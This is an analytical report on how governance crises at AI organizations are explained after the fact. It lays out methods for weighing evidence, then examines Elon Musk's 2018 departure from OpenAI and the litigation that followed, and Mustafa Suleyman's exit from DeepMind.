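# How governance crises at AI organizations get explained after the fact

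## What counts as a governance crisis, and how its explanations can be checked

A governance crisis is a conflict or collapse that puts in doubt who controls an organization, such as when a board fires the chief executive, a founder quits, or the main funder fails. When the news breaks, the organization or the departing person usually gives an official explanation, which often leaves something out. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board, the company cited no disagreement with him in its filing to the US securities regulator. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) recounts later reports of specific frustrations with the company's metaverse policy and of concerns he had raised at the board meeting before he left.

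Seven governance crises at AI organizations, or at their funders, have left enough evidence to set the first accounts beside later ones:

- 2018: Elon Musk leaves the board of OpenAI, which he had co-founded.
- 2019 to 2021: Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, leaves it, and DeepMind fails to win legal independence from its owner, Google.
- 2020 to 2021: Dario Amodei and several colleagues leave OpenAI and found a rival, Anthropic.
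- 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, and AI safety groups that its founders financed lose a main source of money.
- 2023: OpenAI's board fires the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within five days while most of the directors who fired him leave.
- 2024 to 2026: Safety researchers resign from OpenAI or lose their jobs there, some of them with public criticism.
- 2024 to 2026: Staff and the main funder of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, press for change, and its chief executive resigns.

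### The legal structures involved

Most of these organizations had, or wanted, a mission-driven structure, which is a legal arrangement meant to put a stated public purpose ahead of investors' returns. These arrangements differ a good deal in who can enforce that purpose.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute profits to the people who run it. Its directors have a legal duty to serve its purpose, which for OpenAI is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. Nonprofit directors commonly choose their own successors. Outsiders can seldom sue them for straying from the purpose, and in the United States it is mainly state attorneys general who can.

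In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times, for the first round), anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. In 2025 OpenAI converted the company into a public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic also has. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue over how directors strike this balance, so the public has no claim of its own. The duty is also fairly weak, since directors who consider the public benefit and then side with shareholders may well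 have complied.

As a British charity, the Alan Turing Institute has trustees who govern it, must use its resources for its charitable purposes, and answer to a regulator. But a public funder supplies much of its income and can attach conditions to the next grant.

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take its trustees to court. In a purpose trust, the trustees hold property or voting rights to further an aim rather than to benefit particular people, so the founders have to decide who, if anyone, can enforce the trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose part of the company's board, is a purpose trust.

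FTX's founders funded AI safety work through a grant-maker that depended on their fortune. Staff at such a grant-maker can choose whom to support, but without an endowment they cannot guarantee the money will arrive. If the donor goes bankrupt, creditors may ask for past grants back.

In all of these cases, the formal power that the bylaws give a board can differ from its practical power, which is what it can do when staff, funders and partners may leave. An explanation that cites only the bylaws can be accurate and still not show why an outcome happened.

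### Triggers, causes and justifications

People who ask "why did this happen?" may want to know the trigger, the underlying cause or the stated justification. The trigger is the event that made someone act when they did. The underlying cause is the condition without which they would not have acted at all, and the stated justification is what they told others. In August 2024, for example, Starbucks announced that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was stepping down at once, and gave no reason. According to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a study by exechange, a firm that tracks such exits, Starbucks stated in a filing the next day that the departure was a termination "without cause" and had nothing to do with any disagreement. The likely causes were a share price that had fallen by more than 20% in his 17 months, two cuts to the company's financial outlook that year,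 and pressure from two activist investment funds. Starbucks did not explain why the board acted that week.

Rival accounts of a crisis can therefore be compatible. One person may describe the trigger and another the cause, or two causes may each have been necessary. Ray Irani, for example, stepped down as chief executive of Occidental Petroleum in 2011 and stayed on as executive chairman. An earlier team of scholars had coded his departure as voluntary, but Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, read it as a negotiated ouster. The first reading is consistent with his age and tenure, since he was in his mid-seventies and had led the company for 20 years, but large investors had also been calling for change in 2010, which supports the second. Accounts conflict only when their facts are incompatible or when each gives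 a different reason as the decisive one.

We can define an underlying cause fairly precisely by asking what would have happened without it. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, do this for ordinary companies. They estimate how often chief executives leave when performance is high, take that rate as the background level, and attribute any excess to worse performance. If p is the overall exit rate and p₀ is the rate at high performance, the share of exits that weak performance induced is (p − p₀)/p. For example, invented rates of 12% and 6% would give one half. They estimate that weak performance induced close to half of all exits, whereas earlier researchers had classified 20% as forced. The estimate is higher partly because chief executives can freely choose to leave when a company is doing badly. Weak performance probably induced 41% of the exits that standard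 methods label voluntary, compared with 82% of those labelled forced.

This method gives a share across thousands of exits, but it cannot settle any individual case. For a single crisis, evidence of what would otherwise have happened has to come from documents and witnesses, for instance signs that directors were already discussing a dismissal before the event they later cited.

### How much departure announcements leave out

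Corporate governance scholars have studied a similar problem for decades. US law requires listed companies to report the departure of a director or chief executive within four business days. When an officer such as a chief executive leaves, the company must report the departure and its date but need not give a reason. When a director leaves over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the circumstances.

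Eckstein and Granov tested how much candour this rule produces. They collected 54,404 filings that the companies now in the S&P 500 index made between 2016 and 2024, and found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. The companies attributed 4 of them, about 0.1%, to a disagreement, and often that conflict was already public. Directors may keep quiet because two Delaware court decisions raised the fear of personal liability for resigning in protest, and because a reputation as a troublemaker can keep them off other boards later. Companies fear a falling share price, lawsuits and the regulator. The 0.1% slightly understates the companies' candour, since the sample includes executives without a board seat, whose disagreements the rule does not cover. Nobody knows how many of the other 3,821 resignations involved a dispute. Still, a filing that mentions no disagreement is very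 weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI was privately held when it fired Altman, and a charity has no shareholders, so neither had to make such filings.

Gentry and colleagues classified 4,141 departures of chief executives between 2000 and 2018 without relying on the filing's wording. Coders read press coverage and filings and put each departure into one of eight categories. They presumed that an exit was voluntary unless they found sufficient evidence against it, and they used the latest information when the account of an exit changed over time. They counted 2,193 retirements, 870 dismissals for job performance and 153 dismissals for personal conduct or policy violations. The rest were deaths, illnesses, moves to new ventures, mergers and other cases, including 42 for which they found no usable documentation. An independent coder who rechecked 200 cases agreed on 87% of them.

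That is respectable agreement within one team, but agreement across teams was worse. When Gentry and colleagues compared their data with those behind three published papers, the classifications of dismissal differed in 10 to 25% of shared cases, and correlations ran from 0.43 to 0.62. Some scholars had assumed that chief executives who kept a board seat could not have been dismissed, others had assumed the same of anyone over 64, and some had made plain mistakes. Trained readers with the same public record can thus disagree about whether a chief executive left voluntarily, let alone why. The team has since extended the data, as *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021), and invites corrections.

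The firm exechange rates exits on a scale instead of sorting them into forced and voluntary. Its "Push-out Score" runs from 0 to 10, with a point for each of nine warning signs, such as short notice, a short tenure, a weak share price or an opaque reason, and the full 10 for an open dismissal. David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts applied the scores to 1,399 exits from 2017 to 2021 and summarize the results in *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Exits described as "retired", "resigned" or "stepped down" had a wide range of scores, and only words such as "terminated" or "removed" reliably indicated a dismissal. *Most CEO resignations may be terminations* (Board Agenda, 2022) reports that 29% of the exits scored 8 or more, which suggests they were forced, 23% scored 2 or less, and 48% fell in between.

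In exechange's longer dataset, published in December 2025 and covering 2,705 exits since 2017, 30.8% of announcements gave no reason. Executives who left "to pursue other opportunities" scored 7.6 on average and those who left for "personal reasons" scored 7.2, compared with 5.7 overall. Those who wanted more time with their family also averaged 5.7, so that phrase's reputation as a euphemism may be undeserved. Part of the link between vague wording and high scores comes from how the score is calculated, because an opaque reason adds a point.

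*Voluntary or Forced CEO Turnover?* (John, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues that many companies mislead on purpose. In 1,419 announcements, companies about which investors knew little often reported forced exits as voluntary, and their share price then suffered less. An earlier version, *CEO Turnover Announcements and Information Frictions* (2019), gives more detail on a smaller sample of 750 announcements, 125 of them forced. Among companies followed by fewer than ten stock analysts, presenting a forced exit as voluntary was associated with a return about 6.5 percentage points higher over three weeks. The test for forced exits is weak because it counts an executive under 60 as forced out if the press gave no reason such as ill health or a new job, and some of those people surely left by choice.

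None of this work directly measures how often stated reasons are false, because the researchers could not see what the boards were thinking. It is good reason to test an organization's official explanation, but not to assume that the opposite is true.

### Hindsight and self-serving accounts

Later accounts have their own problems, even when the speaker is honest. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated one of them in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and a list of four possible outcomes. One group was told no outcome. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, which was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the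 passage.

In all 24 comparisons, students who believed that an outcome had occurred rated it as likelier than the uninformed group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They also judged the relevance of the evidence differently. Students who had heard of a British victory rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those who had heard of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. In a second experiment, people tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. In a third, they tried to guess what uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points.

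In another study Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. A director who testifies that "we all saw it coming" may be making the same sincere mistake.

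The effect is well known, but its size is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts failed. The more recent, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians with the "answer as if you did not know" design and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The two failed attempts may share a sample, because both add a measure of depressive symptoms and report the null result in nearly the same words. Neither repeated the Nixon design, which produced the finding most relevant to testimony, that people misremember their own forecasts.

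James Bettman and Barton Weitz (1983) coded the causes that companies gave for their results in letters to shareholders and found a self-serving pattern in which managers tended to attribute poor results to outside circumstances more than good ones. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, found the same general pattern in 208 Singaporean annual reports from 1985 and 1994. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, had already described managers' habit of taking credit for good outcomes as a repeated finding. Scholars still dispute whether such managers are trying to improve their image or just see their own plans more clearly than other people's part in events, though Tsang's data fit the second view better.

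Salancik and Meindl found an exception to this pattern in 18 years of shareholder reports. Managers of companies with unstable performance claimed responsibility for bad results as well as good ones, and seemed reluctant to blame the environment. The researchers interpret this as an effort by managers who lack control to look as if they have it. So an admission of fault is not necessarily candid, and a board or founder in a crisis may prefer to say "we decided" rather than "we had no choice" in order to appear in control.

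### Ranking the evidence

These findings suggest an order in which to trust the evidence about a crisis, from the strongest kind to the weakest:

1. Contemporaneous records are emails, messages, memos or diaries that someone wrote at the time of the events, before anyone had to account for them. The writer did not know how things would end, which removes hindsight. But people also write emails to persuade, flatter or bargain, and in a lawsuit each side exhibits the ones that help it.
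2. Sworn testimony carries a penalty for lying, and opposing lawyers can probe it. Witnesses may be recalling events from years before, often with money or reputation at stake, and they answer only what the lawyers ask.
3. Regulators' findings draw on a power to compel documents. A regulator asks whether someone broke a particular law, however, so a decision to take no action does not confirm anyone's story, and a settlement may leave the facts open.
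4. A commissioned review is an inquiry by an outside law firm that the organization under inquiry hires and pays. The lawyers may see everything, but the client sets the questions and decides what to publish; after the review of Altman's firing, OpenAI released a summary only.
5. Named interviews put the speaker's reputation behind the claim. Speakers can leave out whatever they like, and a severance or confidentiality agreement may require them to.
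6. Anonymous reporting can reach people who would lose their jobs for speaking openly. Readers cannot judge the source's motives, or tell whether two sources both heard the story from a third person.

The order is a default. A claim deserves more weight than its place in the list would give it if it damages the person who makes it, or if witnesses on opposite sides agree on it without having had a chance to compare notes. A single angry email may show how its author felt one evening but little about why a board voted as it did. The completeness of the file also matters. The dissertation *I knew it all along* summarizes research showing that people tend to look for earlier events that fit the known outcome and to give them more weight. A reader who goes through old emails after a firing is searching this way.

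Each explanation gets one of four verdicts based on this evidence. It is *supported* when records from the time, or strong later evidence from more than one side, confirm that the facts were as stated and that the decision-makers acted because of them. It is *partly supported* when the evidence confirms some of the facts but not their importance, or shows that the speaker left out another reason of similar weight. It is *contradicted* when stronger evidence than the explanation itself shows that the facts are wrong or that the decision-makers acted for a different reason. It is *untested* when the only evidence is the parties' own statements and anonymous reports, though it may still be true.

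By this standard, Starbucks contradicted its own description of the exit as "stepping down" when it filed the exit as a termination within a day. Meta did not mention a disagreement with Thiel, and that omission remains untested if the later reports rest only on unnamed sources. Minutes of the board meeting where he raised his concerns could provide a test.

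## Elon Musk's departure from OpenAI in 2018

OpenAI (2018) announced Musk's exit in the middle of *OpenAI supporters*, a 20 February 2018 blog post about new donors. OpenAI said he would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise". The only reason it gave was that Tesla, his car company, was becoming more focused on AI, and leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict". The press repeated this explanation the next day, including Huddleston (2018) in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*.

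Six years later Musk sued, and two other accounts came out. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (March 2024), OpenAI wrote that Musk had wanted majority ownership of a planned for-profit company, initial control of its board and the job of chief executive. When his co-founders refused, he suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, and he left soon afterwards. Musk testified that Altman "stole a charity" that Musk had paid for (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He also told the jury that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not grant him a fair share of it (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). In both accounts the founders had quarrelled over ownership, which the 2018 announcement did not mention.

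The record from the time is unusually good, but most of it reached the public through Musk or OpenAI, the opposing sides in a lawsuit. Musk's lawyers obtained emails and a private journal through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents, and quoted short passages. OpenAI published longer versions, also with cuts. Both sides sometimes claim more in their summaries than the documents support.

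### The 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company

Musk had doubts about a pure nonprofit before OpenAI launched. When Altman proposed one in November 2015, Musk replied, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company beside a charity. OpenAI published this email, along with most of the 2017 correspondence, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (December 2024). In other messages from 2015, which Musk's lawyers had, Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years, and Musk answered that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports.

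The cost of computing revived the idea of a company in 2017. In July Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, told Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year, though he thought less than $10 billion of it might be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The next day another co-founder, Greg Brockman, met Musk and sent a summary to Shivon Zilis, the go-between for Musk and OpenAI. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". On 21 July Brockman proposed a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018, and Musk replied that he had a "tentative game plan". Three weeks later an OpenAI program beat a leading human player at the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

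The founders then spent about six weeks bargaining over shares, board seats and the chief executive's job. Zilis reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60% of the shares. OpenAI is the only source for the claim that he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

In mid-September, Musk proposed that he have the right to appoint four directors to the board, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three seats. OpenAI's summary quotes him as saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and omits the end of his sentence, "but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 his four appointees would have had a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. However, new directors would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing ones, so any two directors could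 have blocked a candidate. Musk's four could therefore have kept their majority indefinitely, which gave his co-founders reason to doubt that his control would be brief.

Musk also wanted to be chief executive, and on 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever backed out. They wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that although he claimed not to want this, the talks had shown how much control mattered to him. He had told them he needed the top job so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he also said he hated being a chief executive.

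OpenAI's own accounts omit other parts of this email, which show that Musk was not the only founder who wanted to lead the company or had money in mind. Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman why the CEO title was so important to him and complained that his stated reasons had changed. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

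Musk replied nine minutes later, "This is the final straw". He told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". In a second message he clarified that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which he had withdrawn. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

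OpenAI can cite this exchange as the moment when Musk failed to get control and stopped his funding, while Musk can cite it as his written demand that OpenAI stay a charity. But he had registered a for-profit only five days before, so he is unlikely to have objected to the for-profit form itself. He seems to have feared paying for a company that other people would own.

According to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026), Brockman told the jury that Musk stormed out of a 2017 meeting after the others refused him absolute control. Brockman added, "I actually thought he was going to hit me." He was a defendant whose stake in OpenAI depended on the case, and he was recalling an evening almost nine years earlier, but the emails independently establish the dispute over control.

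### Greg Brockman's diary

Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017 became the most disputed document in the case. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk had by then asked through Zilis for a commitment to the nonprofit. He wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. The two men were working out how to answer.

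Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", using the founders' name for a public benefit corporation. He said they must not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they started a company three months later "then it was a lie". He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and predicted that Musk would one day say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him.

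Musk's lawyers presented these lines as an admission of a secret plan. OpenAI replies that Brockman was working out what would be dishonest so that he could avoid it, and that he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms or told him they had. The longer extracts partly support this. In the same notes, Altman wants Musk to stay on the board, and Sutskever feels that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". Brockman lists a company with a suitable control structure as the first option and a well-funded nonprofit as the second.

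But the fuller text also hurts OpenAI. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman on "still wanting to do the for profit" but left out his next words, "just without him". OpenAI now acknowledges that the others privately considered removing Musk from the board that month, which neither of its 2024 accounts mentions. It maintains that they told Musk and his staff they preferred a company, but it published no message from that autumn to prove it.

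In 2017, Brockman also asked himself in the journal what would take him to $1 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer read this line to Brockman after he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. The line is good evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich, but it has little bearing on why Musk left.

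### The Tesla proposal and the exit

The conflict of interest with Tesla already existed by 2017. OpenAI says that early that year Musk asked it to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues spent significant time on it, and Musk then hired one of them, the researcher Andrej Karpathy. In their September email, Brockman and Sutskever objected to a plan to buy a chip start-up through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximize shareholder returns and OpenAI did not.

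After the negotiations failed, Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars and more to follow, by OpenAI's account. The staff did not want to work at Tesla, so OpenAI looked for money elsewhere. It considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of a new cryptocurrency, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI says Musk agreed to this in mid-January 2018.

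By 31 January Musk had changed his mind. He wrote to the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", that he would not support the coin offering, and that the board was very weak. He was unhappy with how they had managed things, and said he would become much more involved if they fixed the problems. Otherwise he would cut his involvement to "near zero" and "publicly reduce my association", because he would not accept people thinking he had more influence than he did.

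This email is the closest thing in the record to a statement of Musk's reasons, since he wrote it three weeks before he left and was not anticipating a lawsuit. He named two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and suggested that both might happen at once. OpenAI summarizes the email, not quite accurately, as a claim that OpenAI would fail "unless we merged into Tesla". That summary better fits a message from early February, in which Musk forwarded a proposal that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called it "exactly right", adding that only Tesla could hope to rival Google.

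Brockman's answer to the January email explains much of the later quarrel. He told Musk that they should try their "best to remain a non-profit". In the same message he reported a "very large appetite" among wealthy people to invest and said Altman was working on a new fundraising structure. Musk could take the message as a promise to stay a charity, and OpenAI could later cite it as notice that investors were coming.

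Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February, the day of the blog post. According to OpenAI, he encouraged them to pursue their own path to raising billions, and said he would build advanced AI at Tesla because he thought only Tesla could fund it. He wrote at the time that he would keep paying OpenAI's rent and would support it "in spirit", Law360 reports. The announcement said he would "continue to donate", but this was true of little besides the rent. His regular donations had already stopped the previous autumn, though he paid for office space that OpenAI shared with his brain-implant company, Neuralink, until 2020, as TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports.

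### What Musk gave, and what he knew

Musk said in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*. Later figures are less than half that. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others, and the figure given at trial was $38 million. The Republic reports $40 million plus four Tesla cars, with most of the money passing through donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants).

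All of these sums are far below what Musk had offered. In 2015 he urged the founders to announce a $1 billion commitment and wrote that he would "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". Fortune (2026) quotes Vinod Khosla, an investor who backed OpenAI, as saying that Musk "reneged because he wanted to be in control, as far as I can tell". According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had never expected to supply 70% of the cash, when so many of the famous names on OpenAI's website had given nothing. When Musk stopped paying, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs.

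Musk knew about plans for a for-profit company in 2017, because he was negotiating to run one. He kept hearing about OpenAI's plans after he left. In December 2018 Altman told him of a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and offered to discuss fundraising, though not by email. Musk answered, "Sounds good". Nine days later he put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at 0% and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI sent him the announcement of its capped-profit company before publishing it. OpenAI says his only request was that the post make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

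It is less clear when Musk learned how large the company would become relative to the nonprofit. He says he realized that Altman and Brockman had betrayed his trust only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. He complained to Altman in October 2022, and Altman replied that "this feels bad" but that Musk had turned down shares when the company began. Zilis, by then an OpenAI board member, also recalled that he had declined them. Musk could have known that the charity had a commercial arm and still been surprised when it outgrew the charity, so his date isn't absurd. The trial's outcome depended on whether he should have acted sooner.

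### What the court decided

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. That August, he filed the federal case that went to trial. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of enriching themselves unjustly and of breaching a charitable trust by taking gifts made for a specific charitable purpose and using them for something else. He accused Microsoft of helping them. His lawyers asked for the removal of Altman and Brockman and for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

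In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, calling the main question, whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, "a toss-up." Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough, and saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She nonetheless sent the trust claim to trial in January 2026, citing Brockman's diary among her reasons. On the eve of the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*), which were the part of the case most directly about whether his co-founders had lied to him.

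The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, tried to fold it into Tesla and then abandoned it. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, partly with testimony about his firing in 2023, and under cross-examination Altman conceded that he had "told the occasional lie". OpenAI called Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, she did not corroborate his account of the founding commitments. Her closeness to Musk gives this some weight, but it does not necessarily mean that she contradicted him.

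On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit for a charitable trust claim was three years, so he could not sue in August 2024 over a wrong he had known about, or had good reason to suspect, before August 2021. OpenAI argued that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. The judge had twice declined to settle the timing question herself because it depended on disputed facts.

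The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge. Gold and Delouya report that she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's findings, adopted them as the court's own that day, and dismissed the claims.

Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one", and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Savitt has a point about the dates, because the jurors had to reject Musk's claim that he had no reason to sue until late 2022 or 2023. But The Decoder (2026) notes that they answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether anyone breached it, or whether his own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him.

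The trial also left out much of what people mean by OpenAI's mission. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. With the jury out of the room, she remarked on the irony that Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, Ghosh, a law professor, doubted that the courts would ever consider the substance of the case. On 26 November 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 still reported the May defeat as the result and mentioned no ruling on appeal, in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*. The article was about a separate case, unrelated to why Musk left, in which two of his companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring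 with Apple to monopolize the chatbot market. That case is due for trial in Texas in March 2027.

### How the three explanations stand

The official explanation, that Musk left to avoid a "potential future" conflict with his role at Tesla, is *partly supported*. The conflict already existed, since Tesla was competing with OpenAI for researchers and Musk intended to build advanced AI at Tesla. But weeks before he left, Musk was arguing for a merger of the two, which suggests that the conflict did not trouble him much. The announcement also left out the failed negotiations, the halt in his donations and his belief that OpenAI would fail, each of which mattered at least as much.

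OpenAI's account is also *partly supported*, and its evidence is stronger. Musk's emails confirm that he sought control, and if the others had granted it in September 2017, he would probably have been running the company in February 2018. Their refusal was therefore an underlying cause of his departure, but not the trigger, because he stayed on the board for another five months. His January email suggests that he left when he did because he saw no plan that could match Google and had too little influence to impose one. OpenAI's shorter version, in which Musk "walked away" when he did not get control, leaves out those five months and the fact that some of his co-founders wanted him gone.

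Musk's account of his exit is *partly supported*. In 2017 he feared that he was funding someone else's start-up, and Brockman's diary shows that the fear was reasonable. But the record contradicts any suggestion that he left to defend OpenAI's nonprofit form, since he had asked for more than half the shares in a planned for-profit company and then proposed handing OpenAI to Tesla, which is publicly traded. Whether Altman and Brockman betrayed the charity after he left is a separate question that no court has answered.

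## DeepMind: a founder's exit and the failed separation from Google

Musk was also an early investor in DeepMind, which Suleyman founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, and Musk helped start OpenAI the next year partly as a counterweight. When Suleyman left in 2019, DeepMind explained his exit without mentioning an investigation into how he treated staff. DeepMind's talks with Google about independence had begun years earlier and continued after he left.

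The evidence on DeepMind comes from a few company statements, some public filings and a lot of reporting based on anonymous sources. No lawsuit has made its internal documents public, as Musk's did with OpenAI's.

### Suleyman's leave and the first explanations

Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied division, which looked for practical uses for its research, and led its work on ethics. On 21 August, Turner and Bergen (2019) reported in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* that he was on leave "after controversy over some of the projects he led". A DeepMind spokeswoman told them that he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years", but did not say why. According to Business Insider, DeepMind also insisted that the decision was mutual and that it expected him back at the end of the year. Suleyman tweeted the next day that he was taking a break to recharge and looked forward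 to being "back in the saddle at DeepMind soon" (9to5Google, 2019).

Suleyman did not return to DeepMind, announcing on 5 December that after "a wonderful decade" he would join Google to work on applied AI. In a blog post the same day, *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019), Hassabis thanked him for helping to get DeepMind started. Neither gave a reason for the move.

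Journalists filled the gap with theories about Google. The UK's data regulator had found in 2017 that a London hospital trust illegally gave DeepMind 1.6 million patient records for a kidney-monitoring app, a project Suleyman led. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health team, and he lost control of it. Sifted's *Alarm bells ring after Mustafa Suleyman placed on leave from AI lab* (2019) asked whether his leave signalled a rift between DeepMind and Google. *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding* (Shead, 2019) added in December that the earn-out, a period in which the founders could receive further payments for the sale, had ended that March. Suleyman had owned about 5% of DeepMind's shares when Google bought it, so he now had less financial reason to stay.

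These theories started from real events but do not fit well with what he did next. Someone who had fallen out with Google over the health team would be an unlikely recruit for its head office. Once the earn-out ended, he had less money to lose by leaving, yet he worked for the same parent company for two more years.

### What the companies confirmed in 2021

The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account 17 months later, in January 2021. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties after complaints that he bullied staff. Google and DeepMind confirmed part of this the next day in a joint statement to CNBC, whose report appears in The Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*. The companies said they had looked into concerns about his management style "with the assistance of an external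 lawyer", and that as a result he had taken professional training and "is not managing large teams".

The companies would not say what the lawyer had concluded, and the public has not seen even a summary of the commissioned review. Suleyman told the Journal he accepted feedback that he had driven people too hard and that his style was at times "not constructive". He apologized "unequivocally" to those affected. According to Fortune (2022), he later said in public that he had "really screwed up" and had been "demanding and pretty relentless".

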